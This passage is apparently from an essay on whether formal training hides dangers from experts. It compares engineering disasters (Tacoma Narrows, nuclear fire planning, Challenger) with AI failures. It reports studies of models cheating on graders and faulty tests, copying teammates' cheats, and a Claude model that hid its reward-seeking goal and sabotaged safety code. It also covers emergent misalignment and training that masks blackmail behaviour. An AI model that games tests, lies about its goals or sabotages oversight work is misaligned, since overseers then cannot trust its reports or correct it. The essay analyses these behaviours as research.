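The effect of writing about reward is easier to test. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude wants to maximise reward and often cheats to get it. The documents gave no examples of how to cheat. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the share of answers in which the model reasoned about getting reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%. Documents claiming that Claude never cheats reduced reward hacking to 3.5%, but they also raised reasoning about reward to 2.2%. Some of these documents explained that doing what users want is the best way to earn reward, so even a reassuring text can teach a model to reason about reward.

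Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects, including attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's work. But the effect came back in a further experiment, when Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking after post-training and trained them with reinforcement learning in a setting that encouraged cheating. All of them learned to cheat, but those previously trained on the documents about reward-maximising reasoned about reward much more. Hu and colleagues present the results as preliminary because they used far more text on the subject than a model's training data would normally contain, and because one of their models did not cheat more after training on it.

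Suppose a researcher predicts that the next generation of models will reason about reward, and it does. She may take this as confirmation that any advanced AI would. But the models may have done so because of how developers chose to train them, or because their training data included predictions like hers. If she checks only whether her prediction came true, she has no reason to ask whether different training would have avoided the problem. To find out, she would have to compare models that differ only in the suspected cause, as Hu and colleagues and Tice and colleagues did.

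Judging warnings by how well they fit what later happens also penalises the ones that work. If developers fix a fault because of a warning, the predicted failure never happens and the warning looks mistaken, whereas a warning that helped to cause the failure would look correct. Similarly, a medical model that predicts heart attacks looks less accurate when doctors use it to prevent them.

Safety tests can have the same weakness. Tice and colleagues generated all their questions from writing about AI safety, including those with no matching training documents. A low score is therefore evidence that a model handles the dangers the field has described, but only weak evidence about dangers the field has left out. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling their tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved far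 more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike that training. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

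## Engineering failures: dangers left out of the calculation and dangers set aside

Using a theory can lead people into conditions where it no longer works, a form of what MacKenzie calls counterperformativity. In the 1930s, bridge designers relied on a theory that justified lighter bridges, and the lighter bridges moved in the wind in a way the theory did not cover. The best-known example is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 42 miles an hour.

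Investigators of engineering disasters often publish the earlier calculations and memos, so readers can check whether the calculations left out a danger or whether somebody had already reported it. Highly trained specialists designed the bridge, planned for nuclear war and launched the space shuttle Challenger, but they went wrong for different reasons.

### What deflection theory calculated

A suspension bridge hangs its deck from cables. A heavy load pushes a flexible deck down in one place and makes it rise in another, so engineers added a stiffening truss, a deep steel framework that runs along the deck and spreads the load. To decide how strong it had to be, they calculated the bending moment *M*, which measures how hard the load bends the deck at each point. The older method was

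$$M=M_0-hy$$

Here *M*₀ is the bending moment there would be without the cable, *h* is the extra horizontal pull that the load puts on the cable, and *y* is how far the cable hangs below the tower tops at that point. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan added the effect of the cable's change in shape. When the deck sinks by a distance *v*, the cable sinks with it, but the bridge's own weight has already pulled the cable tight with a force *H*, so it resists:

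$$M=M_0-hy-(H+h)v$$

The last term reduces the load on the truss. If a designer doubles the span but keeps the bridge's proportions and weight per foot, *H* doubles. On a long, heavy bridge the cables therefore provide much of the stiffness, and the truss can be shallower. Leon Moisseiff translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge, and Othmar Ammann then left out almost all the trussing on the George Washington Bridge (STRUCTURE magazine, *Galloping Gertie, Part 1*). In 1933 Moisseiff and a colleague extended the theory to a steady sideways wind. According to a course text by Guyer, they calculated that the cables could absorb up to half of the wind's pressure.

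Each bridge that stood gave designers another reason to trust the theory. At Tacoma, the state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had designed a conventional bridge with a truss 25 feet deep. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reports that the federal agency paying for most of the work insisted on hiring Moisseiff, whose design was lighter and cheaper. He replaced the truss with solid girders 8 feet deep. The central span was 350 times as long as it was deep, more than twice the ratio of the Golden Gate Bridge. STRUCTURE magazine (2018) reports that it was also about 3.5 times lighter than the Golden Gate's. It therefore lacked the weight that steadied the George Washington Bridge.

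All the forces in these equations are static, like the weight of parked cars or a steady wind, and none of them changes because the deck is moving. STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reports that the board investigating the collapse found the bridge well designed for the static forces that engineers usually considered. Leaving out the forces that change with the deck's motion was especially dangerous because a deep truss both spreads the traffic load and keeps the deck from twisting in the wind. The theory covered only the traffic load, so when it showed that a truss was deeper than necessary, designers removed protection against twisting that their calculations had never included.

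### Why simple resonance is the wrong explanation

Many physics students learned that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell because of resonance. On this account, the wind pushed the bridge at regular intervals that happened to match its natural frequency, as when somebody pushes a swing in time with its motion. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, trace the story to a newspaper article published two days after the collapse, and then to a film and a popular textbook of the 1960s.

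The engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan pointed out in 1991 that the effect that twisted the bridge keeps growing as the wind gets stronger, whereas resonance should be strongest at one wind speed and weaker above it. Daniel Green and William Unruh add in *Tacoma Bridge Failure* that simple resonance would have required an absurdly precise wind speed. Federal investigators had already called resonance with swirls of air "very improbable" in 1941, as quoted in *A theoretical approach to the interaction between buckling and resonance instabilities* (2008).

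Engineers now usually blame torsional flutter, in which the deck's own twisting produces the forces that twist it further. As the deck tilts, the wind separates from its edge and forms swirls above and below, which push the deck in the direction it is already turning. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a simplified equation, which for a twist of angle θ becomes

$$\ddot{\theta}+(b-a)\,\dot{\theta}+\omega^2\theta=0$$

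Here ω is the natural frequency of the twisting, *b* is the damping, which drains energy from the motion, and *a* is the effect of the wind, which adds energy. After *t* seconds, the size of the twist has been multiplied by $e^{(a-b)t/2}$. If *b* is larger than *a*, the motion dies away. If the wind is strong enough to make *a* larger, the motion grows, even in a steady wind. The bridge twisted about 12 times a minute. If each twist had been 10% larger than the last, the motion would have grown almost tenfold in two minutes.

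Experts still disagree about why the deck suddenly changed from moving up and down to twisting. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by Washington State's transport department, emphasises a cable band that slipped that morning. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) looks for the cause in the structure itself. It also mentions a mathematics textbook that used the Tacoma bridge to supply an application for its theory of another kind of resonance. Having a formula ready seems to have shaped how people explained the disaster, as well as how engineers designed the bridge.

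### The wind failures that designers forgot

Wind had already destroyed suspension bridges at Wheeling, West Virginia, in 1854 and near Niagara Falls in 1889, and John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge to be stable in wind. But by the 1930s, according to WSDOT, leading designers blamed the old collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, the engineering professor J. K. Finch published a history of these failures and wrote that the difficulties "had simply been forgotten".

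WSDOT calls this a "blind spot", and it fits the idea that students can learn a framework's equations without its builders' caution. But it is weak evidence that the mathematics made engineers forget the danger, because half a century had passed since the last major failure and engineers in general knew little about how air moves a bridge. Bridge engineers who have studied Eldridge's design think it would still be standing, but he was following an older practice and may not have foreseen the twisting. Older practices can keep a protection in place even after people have forgotten what it is for.

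Trained engineers also responded once the deck began to move. The authorities fitted hydraulic buffers, which failed after sandblasting damaged their seals. They also hired a professor to test a model in a wind tunnel. Engineers Ireland's *A cautionary tale* reports that on 2 November 1940, five days before the collapse, he recommended holes in the girders or curved panels to smooth the airflow. After the collapse, bridge engineers kept deflection theory and added aerodynamic tests, which the US government now requires for bridges built with federal money.

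### Nuclear war plans that counted blast but not fire

A danger can also stay out of the calculations when everyone knows about it. In July 1943 an air raid on Hamburg started a fire that burned out more than five square miles in six hours. US officials knew about this fire and the ones in Tokyo and Hiroshima. Yet for more than half a century, they predicted blast damage in their plans for nuclear war and left out fire damage. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, examined why in her 2004 book *Whole World on Fire*.

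The omission matters most for large weapons. In clear air, the distance at which a bomb delivers a given amount of heat grows roughly with the square root of its power, while the distance at which it produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root. A bomb 1,000 times as powerful therefore extends the blast about 10 times as far and the heat up to about 32 times as far, depending on how much the air absorbs.

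Eden attributes this to the planners' "organisational frame", their organisation's settled way of deciding which problems to solve and how. The US Air Force's doctrine was precision bombing, which aims to destroy particular targets such as factories. The military hired people who could predict how blast would damage those targets, and they became very good at it. According to Hughes's (2006) summary of Eden's argument in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, analysts concluded soon after the Second World War that fire depended on too many variables, such as the weather, to be predictable. They therefore developed no comparable expertise in fire, and without it fire continued to seem unpredictable.

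In *Whole World on Fire*, a hostile review of the book, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) argues that the analysts were right for most of that time, because there were no reliable methods for calculating mass fires until the 1980s. He accuses Eden of alleging a conspiracy where he sees only inertia, but her account of frames and routines is largely about inertia and doesn't need a conspiracy. He also objects that she opens with a bomb exploding at ground level, when a planner would normally detonate it higher to spread the blast further.

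That criticism may be fair to her example, but it doesn't justify leaving out fire. Zimmerman himself says that blast dominates only up to about 100 kilotons, and that larger weapons are useful mainly for starting fires. He puts Eden's bomb at 100 kilotons, but Hughes puts it at 300, which by Zimmerman's rule would make fire the main effect.

Whether fire was predictable also depended on the scale of the model. Some researchers modelled how fire spreads from place to place, which is sensitive to local detail. The physicists Harold Brode and Theodore Postol treated a mass fire as a single event across a large area, and argued that its range was about as predictable as that of blast. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) says she sided with them because their reasoning was consistent and fitted the historical data. She admits she treated the scientific question as closed while the political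 argument continued. If Brode and Postol were wrong, the planners' omission of fire needs much less explaining.

But even if nobody could predict fire damage accurately, leaving it out amounted to estimating it at zero. Suppose blast destroys everything within three miles, and fire might destroy everything within a radius of three to six miles. The destroyed area is then between 28 and 113 square miles. A planner who leaves out fire because it is uncertain reports 28, the lowest figure in the range. That figure is cautious for judging whether a bomb is sure to destroy a factory, but misleading for estimating how many people will die. Eden describes a briefing on the war plan at which somebody asked how many people the plan would kill. The officer answered that they were discussing "counter-military operations" and continued the briefing.

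Hughes suspects that planners also avoided the subject because fire was too horrible to contemplate or because they feared the public's reaction. Either motive would count as disregard, but Eden looked for such motives and found little sign of them. The best evidence of disregard comes from the early 1990s, when predictions of fire damage nearly became part of war planning, according to the Belfer Center's summary of *Whole World on Fire*. A method existed by then, so the officials who rejected it in 1992 either doubted it or had other priorities.

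### The flights missing from the Challenger graph

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets had let hot gas escape. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to fill a gap. The forecast for the morning of the launch was 31°F, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. After a three-hour teleconference with NASA the night before, Thiokol's managers reversed that advice.

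Much of the discussion was about past damage to the O-rings. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the data in a 1989 paper, and Cherry reprints its introduction for students in *Challenger*. The participants in the teleconference used a graph that showed only the seven flights with damage. They had left out the undamaged flights because they thought these contributed no information. The worst damage was at 53°F, but there was also some at 75°F, so they saw no evidence that temperature mattered.

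The Rogers Commission put them back, and the figures in the table come from its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

| Temperature of the joint | Flights with O-ring damage | All flights |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 20 |

The damaged flights alone are split almost evenly between cold and warm. But every cold flight had damage, compared with only 15% of the warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

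$$\frac{7}{24}\times\frac{6}{23}\times\frac{5}{22}\times\frac{4}{21}\approx 0.003$$

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the data. Dalal and his colleagues instead fitted a curve to the flight data and estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

An expert committee did a similar analysis in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. If *p* is the probability that the main O-ring in a given joint erodes at temperature *t*, its curve is

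$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=8.3-0.17t$$

The probability of erosion is 6% at 65°F and 95% at 31°F. An eroded ring can still hold, and the committee estimated that gas gets past one about 29% of the time. At 31°F, the chance that a ring erodes and lets gas past is therefore 0.95 × 0.29 = 0.28 for each joint, and the joint fails only if a backup ring then fails too. But 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch, so the 95% estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 50% to 100%.

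Leaving out the undamaged flights was neglect, since the data were available and ordinary statistics could have revealed the pattern. More formal training would probably have helped. The engineers also had evidence of another kind: they understood why cold was dangerous. Thiokol even told NASA in its final message that colder O-rings would be harder and would seal more slowly, though it called the temperature data "not conclusive". But this reasoning did not persuade the managers, who wanted numbers. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says the engineers did not have enough data to convince them.

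There had been too few cold flights for engineers to prove that launching at 31°F was unsafe, or for managers to prove that it was safe. The result therefore depended on who had to provide proof, and nobody required it of the managers.

### How O-ring damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because she expected to find misconduct. The commission's report suggested that NASA managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts examining the most controversial alleged violations and finding that they complied with NASA's rules. For example, commissioners were angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch restriction, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review. She concluded that the accident was a mistake rather than misconduct.

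She called the process behind it the "normalization of deviance". The designers had expected no O-ring erosion. When some appeared, engineers analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. The next successful flight seemed to confirm their judgement, which then became a precedent for accepting more damage. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA, told the Rogers Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, about two and a half times the worst erosion found in that type of joint. But an earlier review had approved flights when the predicted worst case was 0.090 inches and the known limit was 0.095, a margin of about 5%.

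Training is part of Vaughan's explanation for why managers and engineers agreed about the O-rings for years. One manager told her, "We are all engineers by training, so by training we think alike". She argues that engineers learn to expect tight budgets, obey rules and accept authority, so compromises between cost and safety seemed normal to them. Of the three cases, this is the closest to trained incapacity. However, training cannot explain why seven of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference opposed the launch and the other eight did not.

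Roger Boisjoly, who had objected most strongly, disliked Vaughan's account. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. The record also shows people simply disregarding a known problem. In October 1985 another Thiokol engineer began a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. That December his colleague Brian Russell asked Thiokol's project director to have the problem marked as closed, although nobody had fixed it, and the director passed the request on to NASA. Russell later told the Rogers Commission that he did this because he had been asked to.

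The Rogers Commission also found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know Thiokol had first advised against it. Vaughan attributes such gaps mainly to the organisation's structure. By the time a risk assessment reached the top level of review, thick packages of charts had been cut to two pages, covered in ten minutes. The problem persisted after Challenger. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes how NASA came in much the same way to accept foam hitting the shuttle's wing before it lost Columbia in 2003.

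### Were the dangers already known?

If people usually know about a danger before a disaster, teaching them another framework won't prevent the next one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. (AUC is a common score for an AI model's accuracy.) The paper says the hazards behind famous disasters were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon", for social, political and economic reasons.

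Some of the examples from Kroll and colleagues fit well. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, ran an internal test that showed its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. Kroll and colleagues also say that objectors need protection and the power to affect the decision, not just permission to object.

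One remedy for setting dangers aside is for managers to commit to a limit before a dispute begins. Large internet companies often set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate in a service, and stop adding features when the service exceeds it. Managers can still overrule the limit, but many companies then require them to explain the decision in a formal review.

But "well-known" can mean known to one engineer or to everyone on the project. Some of the examples in *Unsafe at any AUC* are also failures to notice. In one, developers built a model to find the patients who most needed extra care, and measured need by the cost of each patient's past treatment. The US health system spends less on Black patients for the same illness, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their measure would cause it. Kroll and colleagues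 also argue that people with different backgrounds and expertise notice different hazards, which concedes much of the case for trained incapacity.

Their claim also fits the credit crisis less well than it fits Silicon Valley Bank, because MacKenzie found very few people who had connected the risks. In the Tacoma case, earlier wind failures were on record, but the leading designers did not consider them a present danger.

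### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies the safety of complex systems, argues that accidents can happen even when no component fails. Suppose a pharmacy's AI renews prescriptions unless it receives an objection from a doctor, and a clinic's AI forwards doctors' objections only when a pharmacy requests them. A doctor records that a drug has become dangerous for a patient. The pharmacy's AI doesn't request objections, so the clinic's AI never forwards this one, and the prescription is renewed. The patient gets the drug even though both systems worked as their designers specified.

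Testing each program against its specification would not find this fault, because the fault is in how the programs fit together. The same is true of the ten faithful AIs that ruined a shared resource, since each would have passed a test on its own. Safety engineers therefore call safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and is hard to describe by looking at its parts. Leveson's hazard analysis starts from the harm to be avoided and works back to the conditions that could produce it.

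Kroll and colleagues apply this to AI models. A benchmark, or standard test, measures the accuracy, bias or alignment of a model on its own, and they consider such results necessary but not enough to show that a product is safe. A chatbot that is usually right about medicines may still be dangerous in a hospital where a nurse has to catch its errors without the information needed. If the nurse misses one, people may blame the nurse and leave the arrangement unchanged. A developer would need to test the model together with the people and software it will work with, and check what happens when one of them is wrong.

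That advice is useful, but somebody using a systems approach still has to decide which harms to look for. Kroll and colleagues refuse to consider dangers from hypothetical future AI because they think such dangers distract from real systems. Developers who applied that rule strictly would list only harms that existing systems can cause. Designers who judge a new system by its predecessors can make the same mistake as the engineers at Tacoma, who relied on the record of earlier bridges even though theirs was lighter and narrower for its length.

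### How hindsight changes the evidence

People who know how a story ended look for the decisions that led there, and Vaughan found that this had affected the Challenger inquiry. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify. The public therefore heard about cautious engineers and reckless managers, but heard nothing from the engineers who had agreed with those managers. The commission also reported that a NASA engineer had called the joint's design "unacceptable" in 1977. He had actually written that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and he later joined a team that made the changes he had suggested.

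Some warnings look more dramatic afterwards than they did at the time. In 1985 Boisjoly wrote that an O-ring failure could cause a "catastrophe", but NASA used that word as an official category for the effects of a failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts had the same classification. If engineers write equally alarming memos about 700 parts and one part fails, investigators will find a memo that predicted it. That memo shows that somebody could state the danger, but not that anyone had reason to single it out.

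An investigator can tell whether a warning stood out only by also reading the warnings about parts that did not fail. Anyone who studies only disasters makes the same mistake as the people who plotted only the damaged flights. Kroll and colleagues show that organisations often ignored warnings before a disaster, but their examples can't show how often organisations ignore warnings and nothing happens. Likewise, we can learn little about experts' training from a list of those who missed a danger unless the list also includes the dangers that similar experts caught.

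Eden had the opposite difficulty, because no nuclear war has shown whether Brode and Postol were right about fire. She points out that most studies of technology, including Vaughan's, start from an outcome that nobody disputes. Without one, she had to judge the physics herself and accept that she might be wrong. People assessing warnings about AI systems that don't exist yet have to do the same.

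## Which recent AI failures were foreseen, and by whom

AI systems have now failed in enough ways to compare the failures with earlier predictions. If formal training hides dangers from researchers, the failures they missed should mostly be ones that their mathematics leaves out. The table shows, for each of five failures, whether anyone described it in print before researchers demonstrated it in modern AI systems, what background those people had, whether the warning followed from a formal framework, and whether anyone was testing for it.

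| Failure | Described beforehand? | By whom? | Did it follow from a formal framework? | Was anyone testing for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Yes, in detail | Machine learning researchers | Yes | Rarely in 2016, routinely now |
| Strategic behaviour in training: a model acts so as to look better aligned than it is | Yes | Alignment theorists | Partly, since the argument was mostly in words | Yes, by the time it appeared |
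| Emergent misalignment: training on one bad habit makes a model behave badly in general | Only vaguely | No known specific prediction | No, though existing mathematics can express it | No |
| Cheating that spreads between AI agents | In outline | Social psychologists, writing about people | No, though existing mathematics can express it | Hardly anyone before 2026 |
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Yes, decades ahead | A computer scientist, then health and social researchers | No | Not in standard tests of models |

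These five failures are all well known, and each has a recent study behind it and enough earlier writing to search for predictions, so they are not a random sample. Hindsight can bias such a list, because an old warning stands out once the failure has happened, as Boisjoly's memo about the O-rings did. A warning that training may have unexpected effects would fit all five, so a warning counts as a prediction here only if it describes the particular behaviour. The list also omits failures that nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones a serious blind spot would hide.

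### Reward hacking and hidden goals

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, almost a decade before language models began to cheat regularly on programming tasks. They worked on machine learning at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and their argument came directly from the formalism, in which a system can satisfy its stated objective and still defeat the purpose. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could close its eyes. A robot rewarded for using bleach, because clean offices use a lot of it, could pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues expected such behaviour to become more common as systems grew more complex. They also had some practical evidence, including a circuit that an evolutionary program had designed to keep time, but which had become a radio that picked up signals from a nearby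 computer.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often leading AI agents take such shortcuts when they analyse data. In one of their three tasks, the agent has to predict a number *y* for each row of a table:

$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}$$

Suppose each row gives one month's electricity use in a house. The features *x*, such as temperature, help predict electricity use in any house. The offset *b*ₑ is specific to house *e* and can't be predicted from *x*. The same houses appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can get an excellent score by looking up each house's past average. But a hidden test contains only houses the agent hasn't seen, so the lookup is useless there.

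Across seven agents and all three tasks, 57% of runs exploited such a shortcut. When the instructions didn't warn against shortcuts, an agent told only to raise its score might reasonably think the lookup was allowed, and the rate was 60%. With a warning, the rate was still 54%. In most of the runs with cheating, the agents named the shortcut or questioned the method. Amodei and colleagues had suggested planting loopholes to see whether a system would use them, which is roughly how *BAITBENCH* works.

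Theorists also described strategic behaviour in training before anyone observed it in language models. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a system deceptively aligned if it knows enough about the training objective to seem better suited to it than it is. Such a system could behave well until training ends to keep its developers from changing its goals. *Embedded Agency*, which Scott Garrabrant also co-wrote, discusses the same danger. The vocabulary comes from the mathematics of optimisation, but no theorem shows that training will produce such a system.

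In 2025 researchers at Anthropic observed something similar when they used reinforcement learning to train a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, describes the experiment in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The model learned to cheat. When a user asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not like this. It then answered that it wanted to be a helpful, harmless assistant. When the researchers had it help with real code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

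This matches only part of the 2019 description. The model lied about its goals, but training rewarded it for cheating, so it didn't have to behave well in training to protect those goals. The theory still helped by giving researchers a reason to ask a model about its goals and compare the answer with its reasoning.

### How emergent misalignment took researchers by surprise

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. They didn't train it on any other harmful behavior. Afterwards it also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AIs should enslave humans, though it still answered many questions normally. The effect mostly disappeared if the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to use in a computer security class, so it depended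 on the code being unrequested as well as insecure.

Betley and colleagues call this "a coincidental discovery" in their conference slides. In an earlier project, they had trained models to behave in certain ways and tested whether the models could describe what they had learned. They asked the model trained on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values. It gave itself a low score, and they then checked whether it was right.

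Before publishing, they also recorded what other researchers expected by giving them a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asking how surprising each would be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, quotes Evans, who worked on the study, as saying that these researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, cites this survey as evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment". But Evans calls it "a little survey" and reports no comparison between people with different training, so it can't show that mathematicians were more surprised than anyone else.

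Many people called the result obvious after seeing it. One of them, Colin Fraser, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but he said the result still surprised him. Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome".

The referees at *Nature* also disagreed. In the journal's peer-review file, one referee calls the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another says it should have surprised nobody, because a 2024 study had found that models refuse harmful requests through a single pattern of internal activity, so training that weakens the pattern in one area should weaken it everywhere. Mowshowitz considers the same study and replies that it gives no reason to expect a model to start praising Hitler. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 talk,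 Evans adds that the effect also appears in models that developers haven't yet trained on human preferences, so weakened safety training can't be the whole explanation. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, says that nobody is known to have predicted the effect.

Researchers did have the mathematics to express such an effect. Evans suggests that a model plays a character, and that training on insecure code changes which character it plays. Somebody who is malicious in general would write such code, but so would somebody who is malicious only when programming. If *D* is the training data, the odds between the two are

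$$\frac{P(\text{broad}\mid D)}{P(\text{narrow}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{broad})}{P(D\mid\text{narrow})}\times\frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}$$

Suppose both characters would write insecure code every time, so the first fraction on the right is 1. If the model's original training text makes the generally malicious character 50 times as likely as the other, it is still 50 times as likely after training on insecure code. Any statistician could do this calculation, but it helps only someone who already thinks of a model as choosing between characters. Evans admits that neural networks can also learn very narrow habits, so the explanation is incomplete.

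Predictions have improved as researchers have collected more results. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained 17 models on different sets of examples and measured which of 16 failures, such as deception and flattery, increased. They tested whether a forecaster could have predicted these changes from the examples. Each forecaster's score was how often it rated a failure that increased as more likely than one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, although emergent misalignment was well known by then. A simple statistical model scored 0.80 using the record of earlier experiments, the target model's behaviour before training, and an AI's ratings of how strongly and how broadly the examples encouraged misbehaviour.

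When Chen and colleagues gave the same information to GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 0.785. Its probabilities were less accurate, but it ranked the failures almost as well, so the information seems to have mattered more than the formula. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before the training helps predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. But Chen and colleagues' forecaster covers only failures that somebody has already named, so it would not have discovered emergent misalignment.

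People can also neglect to look for a failure they already know about. According to 80,000 Hours' interview with Evans, Anthropic was using "helpful-only" models, which answer even dangerous questions so that staff can measure a model's capabilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies. Anthropic had not intended this, and the staff who used the models had not realised it, even though the effect was no longer new.

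### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested a hypothesis from social psychology on AI agents. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that people tend to copy others in their group, and that they break rules more readily when they see somebody else get away with it. Vaid, who works at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments to see whether this also happens among agents that write software together.

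Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat in the record that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

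An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat, but 82% of agents cheated when the warning came afterward.

Vaid predicted that approval would drive the copying, and the experiments partly confirm this. Adding one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But much of the remaining copying has a simpler explanation. Honest code could not pass the faulty test, and the agents could see code in the record that did. Machine learning researchers already knew that language models imitate examples they are shown, so they could have predicted some copying without reading any psychology.

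They also had mathematics for it. In some of the experiments, Vaid placed 256 agents in a network where each could see the work of six neighbours. If each neighbour copies a cheat with probability *p*, one cheater leads to 6*p* new ones on average, so cheating grows at first whenever *p* is above one in six. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

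Researchers missed this for so long mainly because, as Vaid points out, most studies of reward hacking tested one model at a time. A model that cheats 7% of the time looks fairly safe when tested alone, as did each of the ten owners' AIs. Others noticed the problem at about the same time as Vaid. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) had appeared a month earlier, and in August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described coordinated behaviour among many agents.

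The results may not apply to every model or task. About 80% of Vaid's 20,111 agents ran on one OpenAI model, and all worked on programming problems. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

### Attachment to chatbots

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist with a degree in mathematics, gave the earliest well-known warning about emotional reliance on chatbots. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, but she still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. He described such reactions with alarm in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

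Later warnings came mostly from people who studied users. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues examined the harm people suffered after coming to depend on Replika, a companion chatbot. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that users felt the chatbot understood them and was always there, and that some felt intense loss when the company changed it or cut the relationship short. The same review describes a group of users who were less lonely than others but showed more signs of problematic use, so a chatbot may both help and harm the same person.

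Controlled studies came much later, and they give a less alarming picture of the average user. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. But three weeks is short, and a devoted user might chat for much more than ten minutes a day.

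*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. However, participants chose how much to use it, so the link may exist because lonely people talked to it more. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but everyone got a chatbot, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without one. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions the researchers registered in advance, which were directly about loneliness and emotional dependence. This shows that researchers were testing for the danger by then, but almost 50 years after Weizenbaum's book.

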